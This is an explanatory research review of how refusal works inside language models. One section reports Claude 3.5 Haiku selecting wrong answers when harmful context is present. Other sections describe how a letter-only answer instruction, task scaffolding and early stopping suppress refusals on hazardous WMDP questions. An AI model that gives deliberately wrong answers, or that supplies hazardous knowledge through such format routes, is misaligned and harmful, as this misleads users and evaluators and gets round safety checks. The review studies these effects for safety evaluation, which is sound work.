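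To test the third explanation, Goel and colleagues looked for the query features that lowered the heads' attention scores when the model withheld the right answer. The feature that stood out is active in ordinary conversations when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else, so they named it "refuse and redirect".

They expected the refuse-and-redirect feature to work against the correct-answer feature, but the two barely interacted. Refuse-and-redirect instead interacted with harm-detection features on the key side, as in the numerical example. In a typical answer-selection head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. If such interactions followed a normal distribution, about one random pair in 3,000 would be this far below average, so a large dictionary would contain many such pairs. This result makes the proposed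 mechanism plausible, but the steering experiments are stronger evidence.

### Changing the features

Goel and colleagues changed the refusal and harm-detection features separately. The table compares their results with the effects of the same changes in the invented example. Its middle column shows only the expected direction of change, because a head's attention share doesn't measure accuracy.

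| Condition | Right option's share in the example | Claude's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 88% | 100% |
| Harmful statement added | 38% | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, refuse-and-redirect suppressed | 88% | 93% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection raised on the wrong option | 73% | 81% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection suppressed on the right option | 92% | No consistent recovery |

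Suppressing the one refusal feature undid 93% of the effect. A narrower test, which changed the feature only where some middle-layer heads compute their queries, undid the same share. This is the best evidence that the feature acts through attention, because the narrower change left its other routes to the output intact. Attention also moved back towards the right option in the answer-selection heads that Goel and colleagues plotted.

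The model recognised the right option in 93% of cases, and suppressing refusal restored accuracy to 93%, but the match may be a coincidence. If the model missed the same questions both times, suppressing refusal corrected every case in which it still recognised the right option. If the missed questions differ, some errors have a cause other than refusal.

Raising harm detection on the wrong option makes that option look dangerous too, which counteracts the mechanism. The model then chose correctly 81% of the time, even though the refusal feature was still active. This result is hard to explain if refusal simply makes the model guess. The refusal feature evidently responds to which option seems more harmful.

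The last row of the table doesn't fit the simple account. In the example, removing the harm signal from the right option works better than any other change, but in Claude it did not reliably help. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection is spread over many features and layers, so suppressing one feature leaves enough of the others in place. The successful change to the wrong option also needed steering at earlier layers, and at more layers, than the refusal feature did. Some of the interaction with refuse-and-redirect comes from parts of the vectors that the dictionary doesn't capture, which could also contribute to the failure.

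Yeo and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in open models, where refusal features had a stronger causal effect on refusal than the harm features that feed into them. A plausible reason is that many separate harm signals converge on a few refusal features, so blocking one harm signal has much less effect than blocking those refusal features.

These tests show that most of the wrong answers depend on the refuse-and-redirect feature, but not that the feature is enough to cause them. Strengthening it on harmless questions would help settle this. If the proposed interaction is the whole mechanism, the feature should have little effect there, because the options would carry almost no harm signal for it to act on.

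### Where refusal comes in the sequence

The model recognises the right option at that option's own tokens. Refusal interferes at a later token, where attention heads attend back to the options to select a letter, and it leaves the earlier recognition largely intact.

The order in which the two features form across layers is less certain. A head computes its query and keys from the same layer's input, so the correct-answer feature and the refusal feature must both form below that head, but either could form at the lower layer. The harmful statement also comes first in the prompt, so the model may detect the user's intent before it reaches any answer option. The experiment does establish that both features are present before the model selects its answer.

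This is the reverse of preemption, since refusal stops the answer, and the answer returned when Goel and colleagues suppressed the refusal feature.

The interference resembles an effect in Gemma 2, where the latent for unknown names reduced certain heads' attention to a name. In both models, a signal associated with declining to answer limits how much information reaches the final position from earlier tokens.

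In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the correct letter was still readable at the final position when the model refused because it was told to. The correct letter might also reach the final position in Claude by a route other than the answer-selection heads. A probe at that position could test whether the letter is there.

### How general the interference is

The base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so it could already recognise and select the right options. The interference appeared only after further training. Goel and colleagues leave open whether that training created the refuse-and-redirect mechanism or extended one that the base model already had, and they don't know which training examples produced it. The model probably learned to offer users a safer alternative, and this tendency carried over to a format in which the only alternative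 is a false answer. Developers are unlikely to have trained it to give wrong letters.

Other models may not behave this way. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3.6-27B with biology and chemistry questions. Excluding refusals and unstable answers, Qwen changed its answer in 73 of 4,056 combinations of question and harmful statement (1.8%). It often acknowledged in its written reasoning that it should refuse, then answered truthfully anyway. So a model can detect harm without changing which answer it selects. The questions and criteria differ from those used with Claude, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

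Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes it as a predecessor. Anthropic published the experiment in a collection of informal updates and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

We can interpret a wrong answer as the model withholding the right one only if the answer key is reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used another language model to check a related set of harm-pressure replies from Llama 3.3 70B. This judge disputed the answer key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers marked against an incorrect key. The Claude experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because Claude gave the expected answer to every question when no harmful statement was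 present. Each wrong answer therefore differs from the one Claude usually chooses, whether or not the key is right.

The mechanism may extend beyond multiple-choice questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined an answer-selection head in the same model across ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the passages that activated it most. The head seems to copy whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant, for example when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or follows a dialogue between two speakers. Luger and colleagues looked closely at only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

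If the head does have this broader role, refusal could interfere with more than the choice of a letter. Goel and colleagues found signs of this in two other situations. When a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, the model tends to recommend a doctor, and a feature for listed symptoms interacts negatively with refuse-and-redirect in these heads. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. They reported no steering tests for either case.

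These results don't show that refusal blocks recall of a fact that isn't in the prompt. Both options were in the prompt, and Claude may be able to judge a printed answer without retrieving the answer independently. Kamath and colleagues examined how Claude confirms that a banana is yellow, and found no clear sign that it first recalled the colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Some attention heads responded when the stated colour fitted "banana", and others when it didn't. The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that Claude had worked out the sum. In a harmful context, Claude could likewise recognise the right option by how well it fits the question, without recalling the answer.

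## Why a forced letter answer suppresses refusal

In Claude, refusal features disturbed the choice between two printed options. The opposite can also happen, when a model told to reply with a single letter answers a question that it would otherwise refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) measured the answer and the refusal in the same models on matched questions about hazardous knowledge. They conclude that the model selects a letter before the slower refusal can take effect. Their measurements better fit the explanation that the instruction to reply with a letter keeps refusal from starting.

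### The same questions with and without options

The questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option questions that experts wrote to measure hazardous knowledge. Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. For the open version, Epifantsev and colleagues removed the options and reworded the 830 questions whose phrasing depended on them. They gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36.

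The multiple-choice and open versions differ in their system prompts as well as in whether they list options. The instruction in the multiple-choice version was to output only the letter of the correct answer, while the instruction in the open version was to answer as accurately as possible.

Llama replied to each open question ten times and Qwen eight times. Llama refused in 10% of these replies and Qwen in 1.3%, so the results for Qwen are based on few questions. In the multiple-choice version, the most probable first token was almost always a letter, even for questions Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open replies. Accuracy was about the same for questions the models had refused in the open version as for questions they had never refused.

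Epifantsev and colleagues take this as proof that the models retrieve knowledge in multiple choice that they otherwise decline to state. That is probably right for many questions, but choosing a listed option is weaker evidence of recall than stating the answer. The paper cites earlier work in which models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing only the options.

The researchers tracked refusal inside the model by using the first token of a typical refusal as a proxy. For Llama this token is "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. Other replies are about nine times as common as refusals, so roughly 87% of the replies that began with "I" were refusals. For Qwen the proxy is "I" or "As", and by the same calculation only about 60% of the replies that began with either token were refusals.

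### Which comes first

A tuned lens at the final prompt position shows the layer at which each token becomes predictable. The table also lists the layer at which the refusal direction peaks, according to Epifantsev and colleagues.

| Event | Llama layers | Relative depth | Qwen layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter rises (multiple choice) | 15–18 | 0.47–0.56 | 22–25 | 0.61–0.69 |
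| Refusal token rises (open) | 11–25 | 0.34–0.78 | 16–35 | 0.44–0.97 |
| Refusal direction peaks | 11 | 0.34 | 16 | 0.44 |

The letter rises quickly, over only three layers, but in both models the refusal token begins to rise several layers earlier and keeps rising after the letter has leveled off. The two curves come from separate runs, so they show when each process normally happens but not how the two interact. Still, a letter that emerges at layer 15 seems unlikely to stop a refusal that would normally be under way by layer 11.

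In Llama-3.1-8B, answers to Rana's harmless open questions also became readable at layer 15, so the letter's timing isn't peculiar to multiple choice either. If hazardous facts become readable at a similar depth, having the answer by then can't be enough to prevent refusal, because Llama refuses many open questions about them. No one has measured when hazardous facts become readable, so this argument is only suggestive.

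Averaging may also explain part of why the letter answer appears abruptly across layers while refusal appears gradually. The refusal curves combine questions on three subjects, including some that Llama refused in only six of ten replies. If refusal forms abruptly for each question but at different layers for different questions, the average will still rise gradually.

The model may choose an option before it chooses a letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, using four-option school science questions. In the middle layers, the probes could already identify the winning option at the line break after the last option. The researchers then reassigned the letters without reordering the options. The probe at the line break still found the winning option's position but no longer predicted its letter. Close to the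 reply, the probe's readings followed the letter instead.

So the letter's rise at layers 22 to 25 in Qwen3-8B marks the end of the selection, and the model may choose an option earlier. But the early signal did not control the output by itself. Wong and colleagues copied the part of the vector that their probe used from one run into another. Copying it at the line break had almost no effect on the letter, while copying it at the last token before the reply had a strong effect.

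### A flat refusal curve that the lens may have produced

In the multiple-choice runs, the probability of the refusal token "I" stayed near zero at every layer. This doesn't establish that refusal never formed, because Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate tuned lens for each format. Each lens learns to match the model's final output, which is nearly always a letter in the multiple-choice runs. The multiple-choice lens can therefore learn to give "I" a low probability whatever the middle-layer vector contains, and its constant offset $b_\ell$ alone could do this.

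The letter's timing is less vulnerable to this problem because a constant offset can favour letters over words, but it can't identify which of the four letters is correct for a given question. That information has to come from the vector. A fairer test of refusal would apply the same lens to both formats, or train it on a mixture of the two.

### The refusal direction is weak before the letter appears

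The refusal direction provides a measure that doesn't depend on the lens. Epifantsev and colleagues computed this direction from refused and answered prompts in BeaverTails, a separate collection of safety prompts, then took its cosine similarity with the model's vector for each question. They found the following at layer 11 of Llama for the questions the model mostly refused in the open version:

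| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |
| Hazardous questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |

The open version raises the cosine 0.08 to 0.09 above the harmless level, while the multiple-choice version raises it by less than 0.01. The order is the same in Qwen, but all the values for the hazardous questions are close to zero, and the researchers treat that result as suggestive.

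For Llama, they read these vectors at the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens before the final prompt position. This matters for the claim of preemption because the letter becomes predictable at the final position, at layers 15 to 18, and nothing that happens there can affect layer 11 at an earlier token. Whatever weakened the refusal signal had therefore acted before the letter emerged.

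Judging by the layers involved, an earlier choice among the options is unlikely to have suppressed refusal, though it could in principle, since the options come before that marker. In a simple test with colours, Wong and colleagues found that a probe at the line breaks identified the right option without error from layer 12 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and from layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. These are relative depths of 0.43 and 0.56, compared with 0.34 and 0.44 for the peak of the refusal direction in the two models that Epifantsev and colleagues tested. A weaker signal about the options may exist in earlier layers.

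The multiple-choice format itself could also explain the low cosine. It may add a large component to the vector that has nothing to do with danger, which would change the vector's cosine with any fixed direction. Epifantsev and colleagues do not report the cosine for harmless multiple-choice questions. If it were −0.05, the hazardous questions, at 0.035, would be as clearly separated from the harmless ones as they are in the open format.

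Comparing questions within the multiple-choice format gives better evidence, because the format is constant. When the questions are open, the cosine rises from those Llama never refuses to those it usually refuses, but this ordering disappears in the multiple-choice versions of the same questions. In that format, the signal that normally accompanies refusal is therefore no longer related to how often Llama refuses the open version, at least at this layer and token.

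Even with a weak refusal signal, the model may still have recognized the danger, since Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Layer 11 is a poor place to tell them apart in Llama-3.1-8B, though, because the two directions are most alike around that layer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also selected layer 11 for the refusal direction in this model, but at the final prompt position. Repeating the cosine measurement at that position, and adding a harmfulness direction, would show what the model still represents at the token where it picks a letter.

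### Removing the heads that promote letters

Epifantsev and colleagues tried to test for preemption by disabling attention heads that promote the answer letters. They scored each head $j$ by what it adds directly to the four letters' output scores:

$$g_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{y\in\{A,B,C,D\}} w_y^\top\,\mathrm{LN}(o_j(x))\right]$$

where $o_j(x)$ is the head's output on question $x$, $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final rescaling step and $w_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for letter $y$. They then replaced the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads, either with zero or with their average on open questions that the model never refused.

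Removing these heads lowered the correct letter's probability from about 0.77 to about 0.65 on questions that Llama usually refused in the open version and got right in multiple choice. It also raised the probability of "I" from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers had almost no effect, so the result is specific to these heads.

But the heads are in layers 24 to 31, well above the layers where the letter becomes predictable and above nearly all of the range where refusal normally builds up. Removing a head at layer 24 can't change anything below it, so the experiment doesn't affect the supposedly decisive selection at layers 15 to 18. The extra probability for "I" must come from a refusal signal that either was already present below layer 24 or formed in the last few layers.

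*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages in how Llama 3.1 8B and other models answer multiple-choice questions. Attention in one to three middle layers selects the answer, and a few heads in later layers then raise the chosen letter's probability. In OLMo 7B, copying the final position's vector at layer 24 of 32 from another run was enough to switch the letter, and a single head caused most of this effect. The letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. The heads that Epifantsev and colleagues removed from Llama look more like the later heads, which raise the letter's probability, than the middle-layer attention that selects the answer.

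Their scoring method also suggests this, because $g_j$ adds up all four letters, so a head can rank highly by promoting letters in general without favouring the correct one. Wiegreffe and colleagues found in OLMo that the heads that promote letters are mostly the ones that distinguish between them, so the removed heads may do both. Testing preemption would require disabling the selecting heads in earlier layers and checking whether refusal then rises over the next few layers.

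The effect is also small. When the prompt includes the options but no instruction to reply with a letter, "I" has a probability of about 0.5 on questions of this kind. Removing the heads restored less than a tenth of that. In Qwen, removing them left the letter answer in place and didn't bring back refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues add in their limitations section that the same thing happened "under the letter-forcing system prompt", but they don't make clear whether this includes Llama. If it does, the removal also fails in Llama under the instruction whose effect it was meant to explain.

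### The instruction matters more than the options

The most informative experiment changes only the prompt. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when they were multiple choice. Every prompt included the four options and up to two further sentences. One described the task as a multiple-choice question with a single correct option, and the other was an instruction to reply with only the letter.

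| Prompt | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|
| Question and options | about 0.5 |
| With the description of the task | 0.34–0.52 |
| With the description and the letter instruction | about 0.05 |

With the letter instruction, the correct letter reached a probability of about 0.75. The result was the same across three wordings and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's turn. Qwen also settled on a letter only with the instruction, though this test used just 40 questions.

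The options alone left "I" at about 0.5, and the letter instruction then lowered it tenfold. If the presence of an easily selected option stopped refusal, the options should have been enough. Epifantsev and colleagues attribute the result to the answer-format instruction, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that fast selection preempts refusal.

Selecting an option and refusing can coexist, at least when a model has been told to refuse. In the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the correct letter was still readable as Qwen2.5-7B began its refusal. This counts against preemption even if the model doesn't start selecting an option until someone asks for a letter. The probes of Wong and colleagues don't settle when selection starts, because their prompts always led up to a letter.

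The instruction could also act much earlier than the selection. In all the published templates it comes before the question, so every token of the question and the options can attend to it. The model can therefore process a dangerous question as an exam item from the first word. Gupta and colleagues found a compatible order in tasks with a fixed set of answers, where early layers move the valid options to the top of the ranking and later layers choose among them. On this account, the instruction first narrows the reply to four letters, which leaves little room for a refusal, and the model then works out which letter is right.

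Forcing a letter answer would affect other kinds of refusal too. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Góral and others in which chat models given only wrong options tended to pick one when they should have declined. The questions were not dangerous, so a general pressure to produce one of the listed options explains this behaviour more easily than anything specific to safety.

Two simple experiments would test the explanation. The first puts the letter instruction after the question and options, where it can't influence how the model reads them. The second measures the cosine with the refusal direction when the prompt includes the options but not the instruction. If the instruction keeps refusal from starting, this cosine should be high and should drop once the instruction is added.

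### Absent or outvoted

All the results on "I" share a weakness, because a token's probability depends on the scores of its rivals. For a token with score $z_t$,

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary. A low probability for "I" could mean that its score is low. It could also mean that the score is as high as ever and the letters have overtaken it.

Suppose that without the letter instruction, "I" has a probability of 0.5, the four letters together have 0.2, and all other words 0.3. Now let the instruction raise each letter's score by 3.8 and change nothing else. The letters' combined weight grows about 45-fold, which raises their combined probability to 0.92 and lowers that of "I" to 0.05. These invented numbers reproduce the reported fall from 0.5 to 0.05 without any weakening of the refusal.

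The same reasoning applies to the removed heads. Removing them reduced the correct letter's probability from about 100 times that of "I" to about 13 times, a drop of roughly 2 in the difference between their scores. The researchers chose these heads because they add to the letters' scores, so removing them should shrink this difference even if the refusal signal doesn't change. The extra probability for "I" may therefore come from the letter's lower score rather than from renewed refusal.

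Wiegreffe and colleagues report both scores and probabilities, partly because tokens with different scores can all have probabilities near zero. Reporting both for "I" would help here, as would comparing it with words that don't open refusals. In the open format, "The" and "To" begin 31% and 28% of Llama's other replies. If the instruction lowers the probability of "I" by a much larger factor than it lowers theirs, it probably weakens the refusal itself. If all three probabilities fall by the same factor, the letters have just taken probability from all three words.

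Epifantsev and colleagues also removed the refusal direction during multiple-choice runs and found the letters' probabilities almost unchanged. This result can't show whether refusal was absent or outweighed, because the probability of "I" was already below 0.01 and the letters therefore had almost nothing to gain in either case. Removing the direction when the options are present without the letter instruction would be more informative.

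The low cosine at layer 11 is the main reason to think that refusal is weakened early and not only outweighed at the end. However, the measurement lacks a harmless multiple-choice baseline, and the result is clear in only one model. The instruction could also weaken refusal early while the late heads add to the letter's lead. Neither effect requires preemption.

### Safety tests scored by letter

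A multiple-choice score on WMDP measures how well a model picks out correct hazardous information, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse to provide that information in a conversation. A model can score high while refusing every open question, or score low because it knows little, even if it refuses nothing. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend also testing the same questions in open form.

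Some scoring rules can't detect refusal. A common rule, which Wiegreffe and colleagues also use, compares only the probabilities of the four letters and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Under this rule, a model could give a probability of 0.9 to "I", as the start of a refusal, and still be scored as choosing one of the letters. Recording the most probable token in the whole vocabulary avoids this problem, but it doesn't undo the effect of instructing the model to answer with a letter.

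Format effects vary too much in size and direction for a fixed correction. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models identical questions with and without answer options. Without options, safety scores were 4.8 percentage points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but scores on a general knowledge test were 9.2 points lower. None of these tests measures refusal of hazardous questions, so they don't confirm the effect on WMDP. Gringras also scored multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option and open answers by using a language model as judge, and attributes the gaps to the whole measuring procedure.

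That caution applies to WMDP as well. Epifantsev and colleagues counted open refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and multiple-choice refusals by checking whether the top token was a letter. Gringras found that using a keyword-based refusal classifier instead of a language-model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The gap in Llama, from mostly refusing to almost never refusing, is probably too large to be only a scoring artefact, but its exact size depends on how refusals are counted.

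The format can change during a test without the evaluator noticing. Gringras also tested a setup that splits a task among several calls to the same model and then combines their answers. The splitting step removed the answer options from most of the calls, so the model answered open questions in a nominally multiple-choice test. Measured safety was 7.3 points lower with this setup than with direct questions, averaged over six models and four benchmarks. An evaluator testing whether a model will refuse therefore has to check the prompt that each call receives, including any instruction about the form of the reply.

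## Whether memorised text can get ahead of a refusal

The forced-letter experiments gave little support to the idea that a quickly selected answer preempts a refusal. Memorised text may be more likely to do so. A phrase such as "make a mountain out of a" has only one plausible next word, and some experiments suggest that a model's lower layers already favour it. If refusal forms in higher layers, the model favours the memorised word before the refusal forms. How much this early lead matters depends on how the layers' contributions combine and how far later layers can still change the result.

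### How a memorised word rises through the layers

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, followed memorised words through small, older models. They wanted phrases with a single correct last word that a model could not guess from a fragment. "It's raining cats and dogs" is a poor test because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". Removing short and guessable idioms left 814. The medium-sized GPT-2, which has 24 layers, completed 364 of them correctly, and Haviv and colleagues counted these as memorised.

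Under the logit lens, recall of a memorised word had two phases. In the lower layers, the word climbed from an average rank of about 6,000 to near the top, while its probability stayed close to zero. Its probability then rose steeply, to more than 0.6 at the last layer, compared with about 0.2 for the model's predictions on other idioms and on ordinary Wikipedia text. In the large GPT-2, which has 36 layers, the word's probability was still below 0.1 at layer 20. A memorised word can therefore rank near the top halfway up the model while its probability is still low.

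Haviv and colleagues tested which layers matter by splitting each MLP's output in the medium model into many small contributions. For 100 memorised idioms, they set all but the ten largest contributions to zero, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the first layer changed every prediction. The effect fell sharply over the first ten layers and more slowly after that. In the upper layers, zeroing contributions rarely changed the predicted word and mostly lowered its probability.

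This suggests that lower layers select the word and upper layers make the model more confident in it. But damage to a low layer affects every layer above it, so removals there should have larger effects even if the memory is stored elsewhere. The first layer's result, especially, may reflect general damage to the model.

The same two phases appeared for 786 facts that the medium model completed correctly, except that the average probability of the predicted word fell from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues think this is because facts often have several valid completions. In 82 of 100 prompts they checked, the top five tokens included more than one valid completion. On a single prompt, a fall of that size would mean the word's score dropped by about 1.8 relative to other words. The last layers can therefore remove most of a leading word's probability even in a model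 with no refusal training.

### Stored in low layers, completed in high ones

Newer studies examine longer passages. They usually call a sequence memorised if the model, given 32 tokens from its training data, reproduces the next 32 exactly. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, asked which parts of Pythia models learn such sequences. They broke down the effect of one more exposure to a sequence on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts that sequence:

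$$\Delta\,\text{loss} = -\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the update, and $u$ is the change that the exposure subtracts from the model's parameters. The higher the cosine, the more directly an exposure teaches the model that sequence. In Pythia-1B, the cosine averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised sequences with more than five copies in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer memorised sequences, and about 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorised. For the memorised sequences, it was highest in the lower layers and in the MLPs.

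Eichin and colleagues then set the most influential parameters to zero, excluding the token embeddings. Removing a tiny fraction of the parameters stopped the model from reproducing the passages and barely affected its loss on other text. Most of these parameters were in attention layers, though, and in models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the reproduction. The MLPs may therefore store much of the memorised text while attention controls access to it. The study used only 32 sequences of each kind and simulated the training updates. It also located the parameters involved but not the layer at which the next word becomes the leading prediction.

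Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, measured that timing with the logit lens in 20 models from six families. For both memorised and unmemorised text, the probability of the next token rose slowly through the early layers and then jumped in the later ones, so the late jump seems to be how models produce output in general. But memorised tokens were clearly more probable in the later layers, often by more than 0.5, and became predictable well before the last layer.

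Chen and colleagues also added noise at the first layer. Higher layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less successfully for memorised sequences. The researchers hypothesise that early layers prepare the memorised text and later layers activate it. The noise result fits this, but it doesn't establish where the preparation happens, because noise added at the first layer reaches every layer.

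Some memorised text may depend mainly on the highest layers. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained classifiers of the kind used for images on the attention patterns of three Pythia models. The classifiers distinguished unmemorised text from guessed text, which the models could largely predict from the preceding words, for example because it contained repetition, and from recalled text, which the models had to retrieve from memory. In the 36-layer Pythia-12B, the attention patterns most distinctive of guessed text peaked at layer 6, while those for recalled text peaked at the last layer. At that layer, tokens attended mostly to the few tokens just before them.

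A classifier can use a pattern that the model doesn't use to produce the text, and Dentan and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis. But they cite an intervention in which Menta and colleagues reduced memorisation by switching off attention in the highest layers, while preserving the model's general performance. So a memorised passage may need the same top layers in which chat models write much of their refusal, which would give it little or no head start over the refusal.

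### Why being first is not enough

Suppose, however, that the memorised word does come first. A token's final score is still the sum of what all the layers contribute. If $a$ is the total for the memorised word and $r$ the total for a word that opens a refusal, then refusal's share of the probability between them is

$$p_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{a}+e^{r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{a-r}}$$

In an invented example, the lower layers add 8 to the score of the memorised word and the upper layers add 11 to the score of the refusal word. The refusal word leads by 3, which gives it about 95% of the probability. The result would be the same if the refusal contribution came first.

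Halving the refusal contribution to 5.5 puts the memorised word ahead by 2.5 and cuts refusal's share to about 8%. This counts as preemption only if the early answer caused the refusal contribution to shrink. If the request simply seemed less harmful, refusal would have been weak anyway.

The model also rescales the vector before computing the scores. This multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it can change the size of the lead but not which word leads. With a factor of one half, the 95% in the example would become 82%.

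Real refusals can have larger margins than the one in the example. Foo and Lee measured an average refusal margin of 6.85 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which means that refusal openings were together about 940 times as probable as compliant ones. An early answer would have to gain nearly 7 points to match the refusal.

An early lead can also disappear before the output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) tested this with the refusal token of a multilingual model. Adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 raised the token's log-probability there by 1.7, but the gain faded within about two layers. By layer 18, the log-probability was −39.7, compared with −38.4 without the intervention. The token had almost no chance of being chosen in either case, and a naturally retrieved word might keep its lead longer than one raised by an intervention. Still, the result shows that later layers can lower a token's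 score as well as raise it.

### What preemption would require

Let $m_\ell$ be the answer's lead over refusal after layer $\ell$, and $\Delta_k$ the amount by which layer $k$ changes that lead. After the last layer, $L$, the lead is

$$m_L = m_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\Delta_k(h_{k-1})$$

The answer outscores the refusal if $m_L$ is positive. Each $\Delta_k$ depends on $h_{k-1}$, the state from the layers below. Within one forward pass, an early answer can therefore outscore the refusal either because its margin is too large for later layers to reverse or because it changes what those layers compute.

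An early answer could beat a refusal if its margin were large enough. If refusal contributes 11, the answer has to contribute more than 11. Being early gives it no advantage, because the same contribution from the top layer would have the same effect. The refusal signal also forms at full strength and is only outweighed, so this isn't preemption in the strict sense of stopping a refusal from forming.

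**A refusal deprived of its input.** Suppose refusal would contribute $r_0$ on its own, but the early answer reduces this by $d$. The answer then wins if

$$a > r_0 - d$$

In the example, $d$ has to exceed 3. An early answer could cause such a loss by drawing attention away from the words that carry the harm signal. It could also shrink the harm signal, because each layer rescales its input to a roughly fixed length before processing it. Suppose the harm signal has length 3 in a vector of length 10, a ratio of 0.30. Adding an answer component of length 10 at right angles to that vector raises the total length to 14.1 and lowers the ratio to 0.21. If the refusal contribution shrank in proportion, it would fall from 11 to about 7.8, just below the answer's 8.

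But the answer component would then have to be as long as the rest of the vector, which seems unlikely for a single word. A readable answer also didn't prevent a refusal in the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues.

Once the model has written part of an answer, a later refusal can't remove it. This depends on the order of tokens, not the order of layers. Chua and colleagues found that a refusal signal can arise after a reply has begun, sometimes too late to change it.

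But the first token doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harmfulness direction in a single pass did not produce a refusal, but adding it at every step of the reply did in many cases, with a recovery score of 0.65 (interval 0.50 to 0.78). The model can therefore build up a refusal over several tokens.

Interventions could show whether the early answer outscores refusal or disrupts the input that later layers need to produce it. An experimenter could subtract the early answer's contribution from the final scores only, leaving the input to every layer unchanged. If refusal then wins, the answer had been outscoring it. The experimenter could also remove the answer before the later layers process it. If the refusal word's own score rises, and not only its probability, the answer had been suppressing refusal in those layers.

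### Stopping the computation early

If answers are ready before refusals, a model that stops partway through its layers should be able to answer but not refuse. Ordinary models are hard to test this way because their middle layers rarely produce usable text. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) used models that pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times. Each pass is a loop, and the number of loops can vary without changing the weights.

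The table shows the refusal gap for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally runs four loops. The gap is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

| Loops | Maths problems solved | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.83 |

After one loop, a probe could already separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four. Recognition of harm therefore comes well before the full tendency to refuse. The evidence that problem-solving also comes before refusal is weaker. After one loop, the model had reached 40% of its full accuracy on the maths problems and 16% of its full refusal gap, a statistically clear difference. Two other Ouro models showed the same order, but their confidence intervals did not rule out a difference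 of zero.

These results count against preemption, even though refusal develops late. The model can solve most of the maths problems after two loops, yet its refusals become more selective as it continues, and at full depth it refuses 87% of harmful prompts. So being able to answer early doesn't seem to prevent a later refusal. Stopping the run early has much the same effect as halving the refusal contribution in the invented example, because the later loops never add their part of the refusal.

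The comparison is limited because the maths problems and the harmful prompts are different questions, and neither requires the model to recite memorised text. Each Ouro loop also runs the model's whole stack of layers, so one loop doesn't correspond to an early layer in an ordinary model. When Azizi and colleagues ran only three-quarters of the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, it solved less than 1% of the maths problems.

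How late refusal develops also depends on training. With standard safety training, the refusal gap after one loop was 0.118. When Azizi and colleagues applied the same training at randomly chosen depths, the gap rose to 0.399. Refusal may develop late partly because developers usually train it only at full depth.

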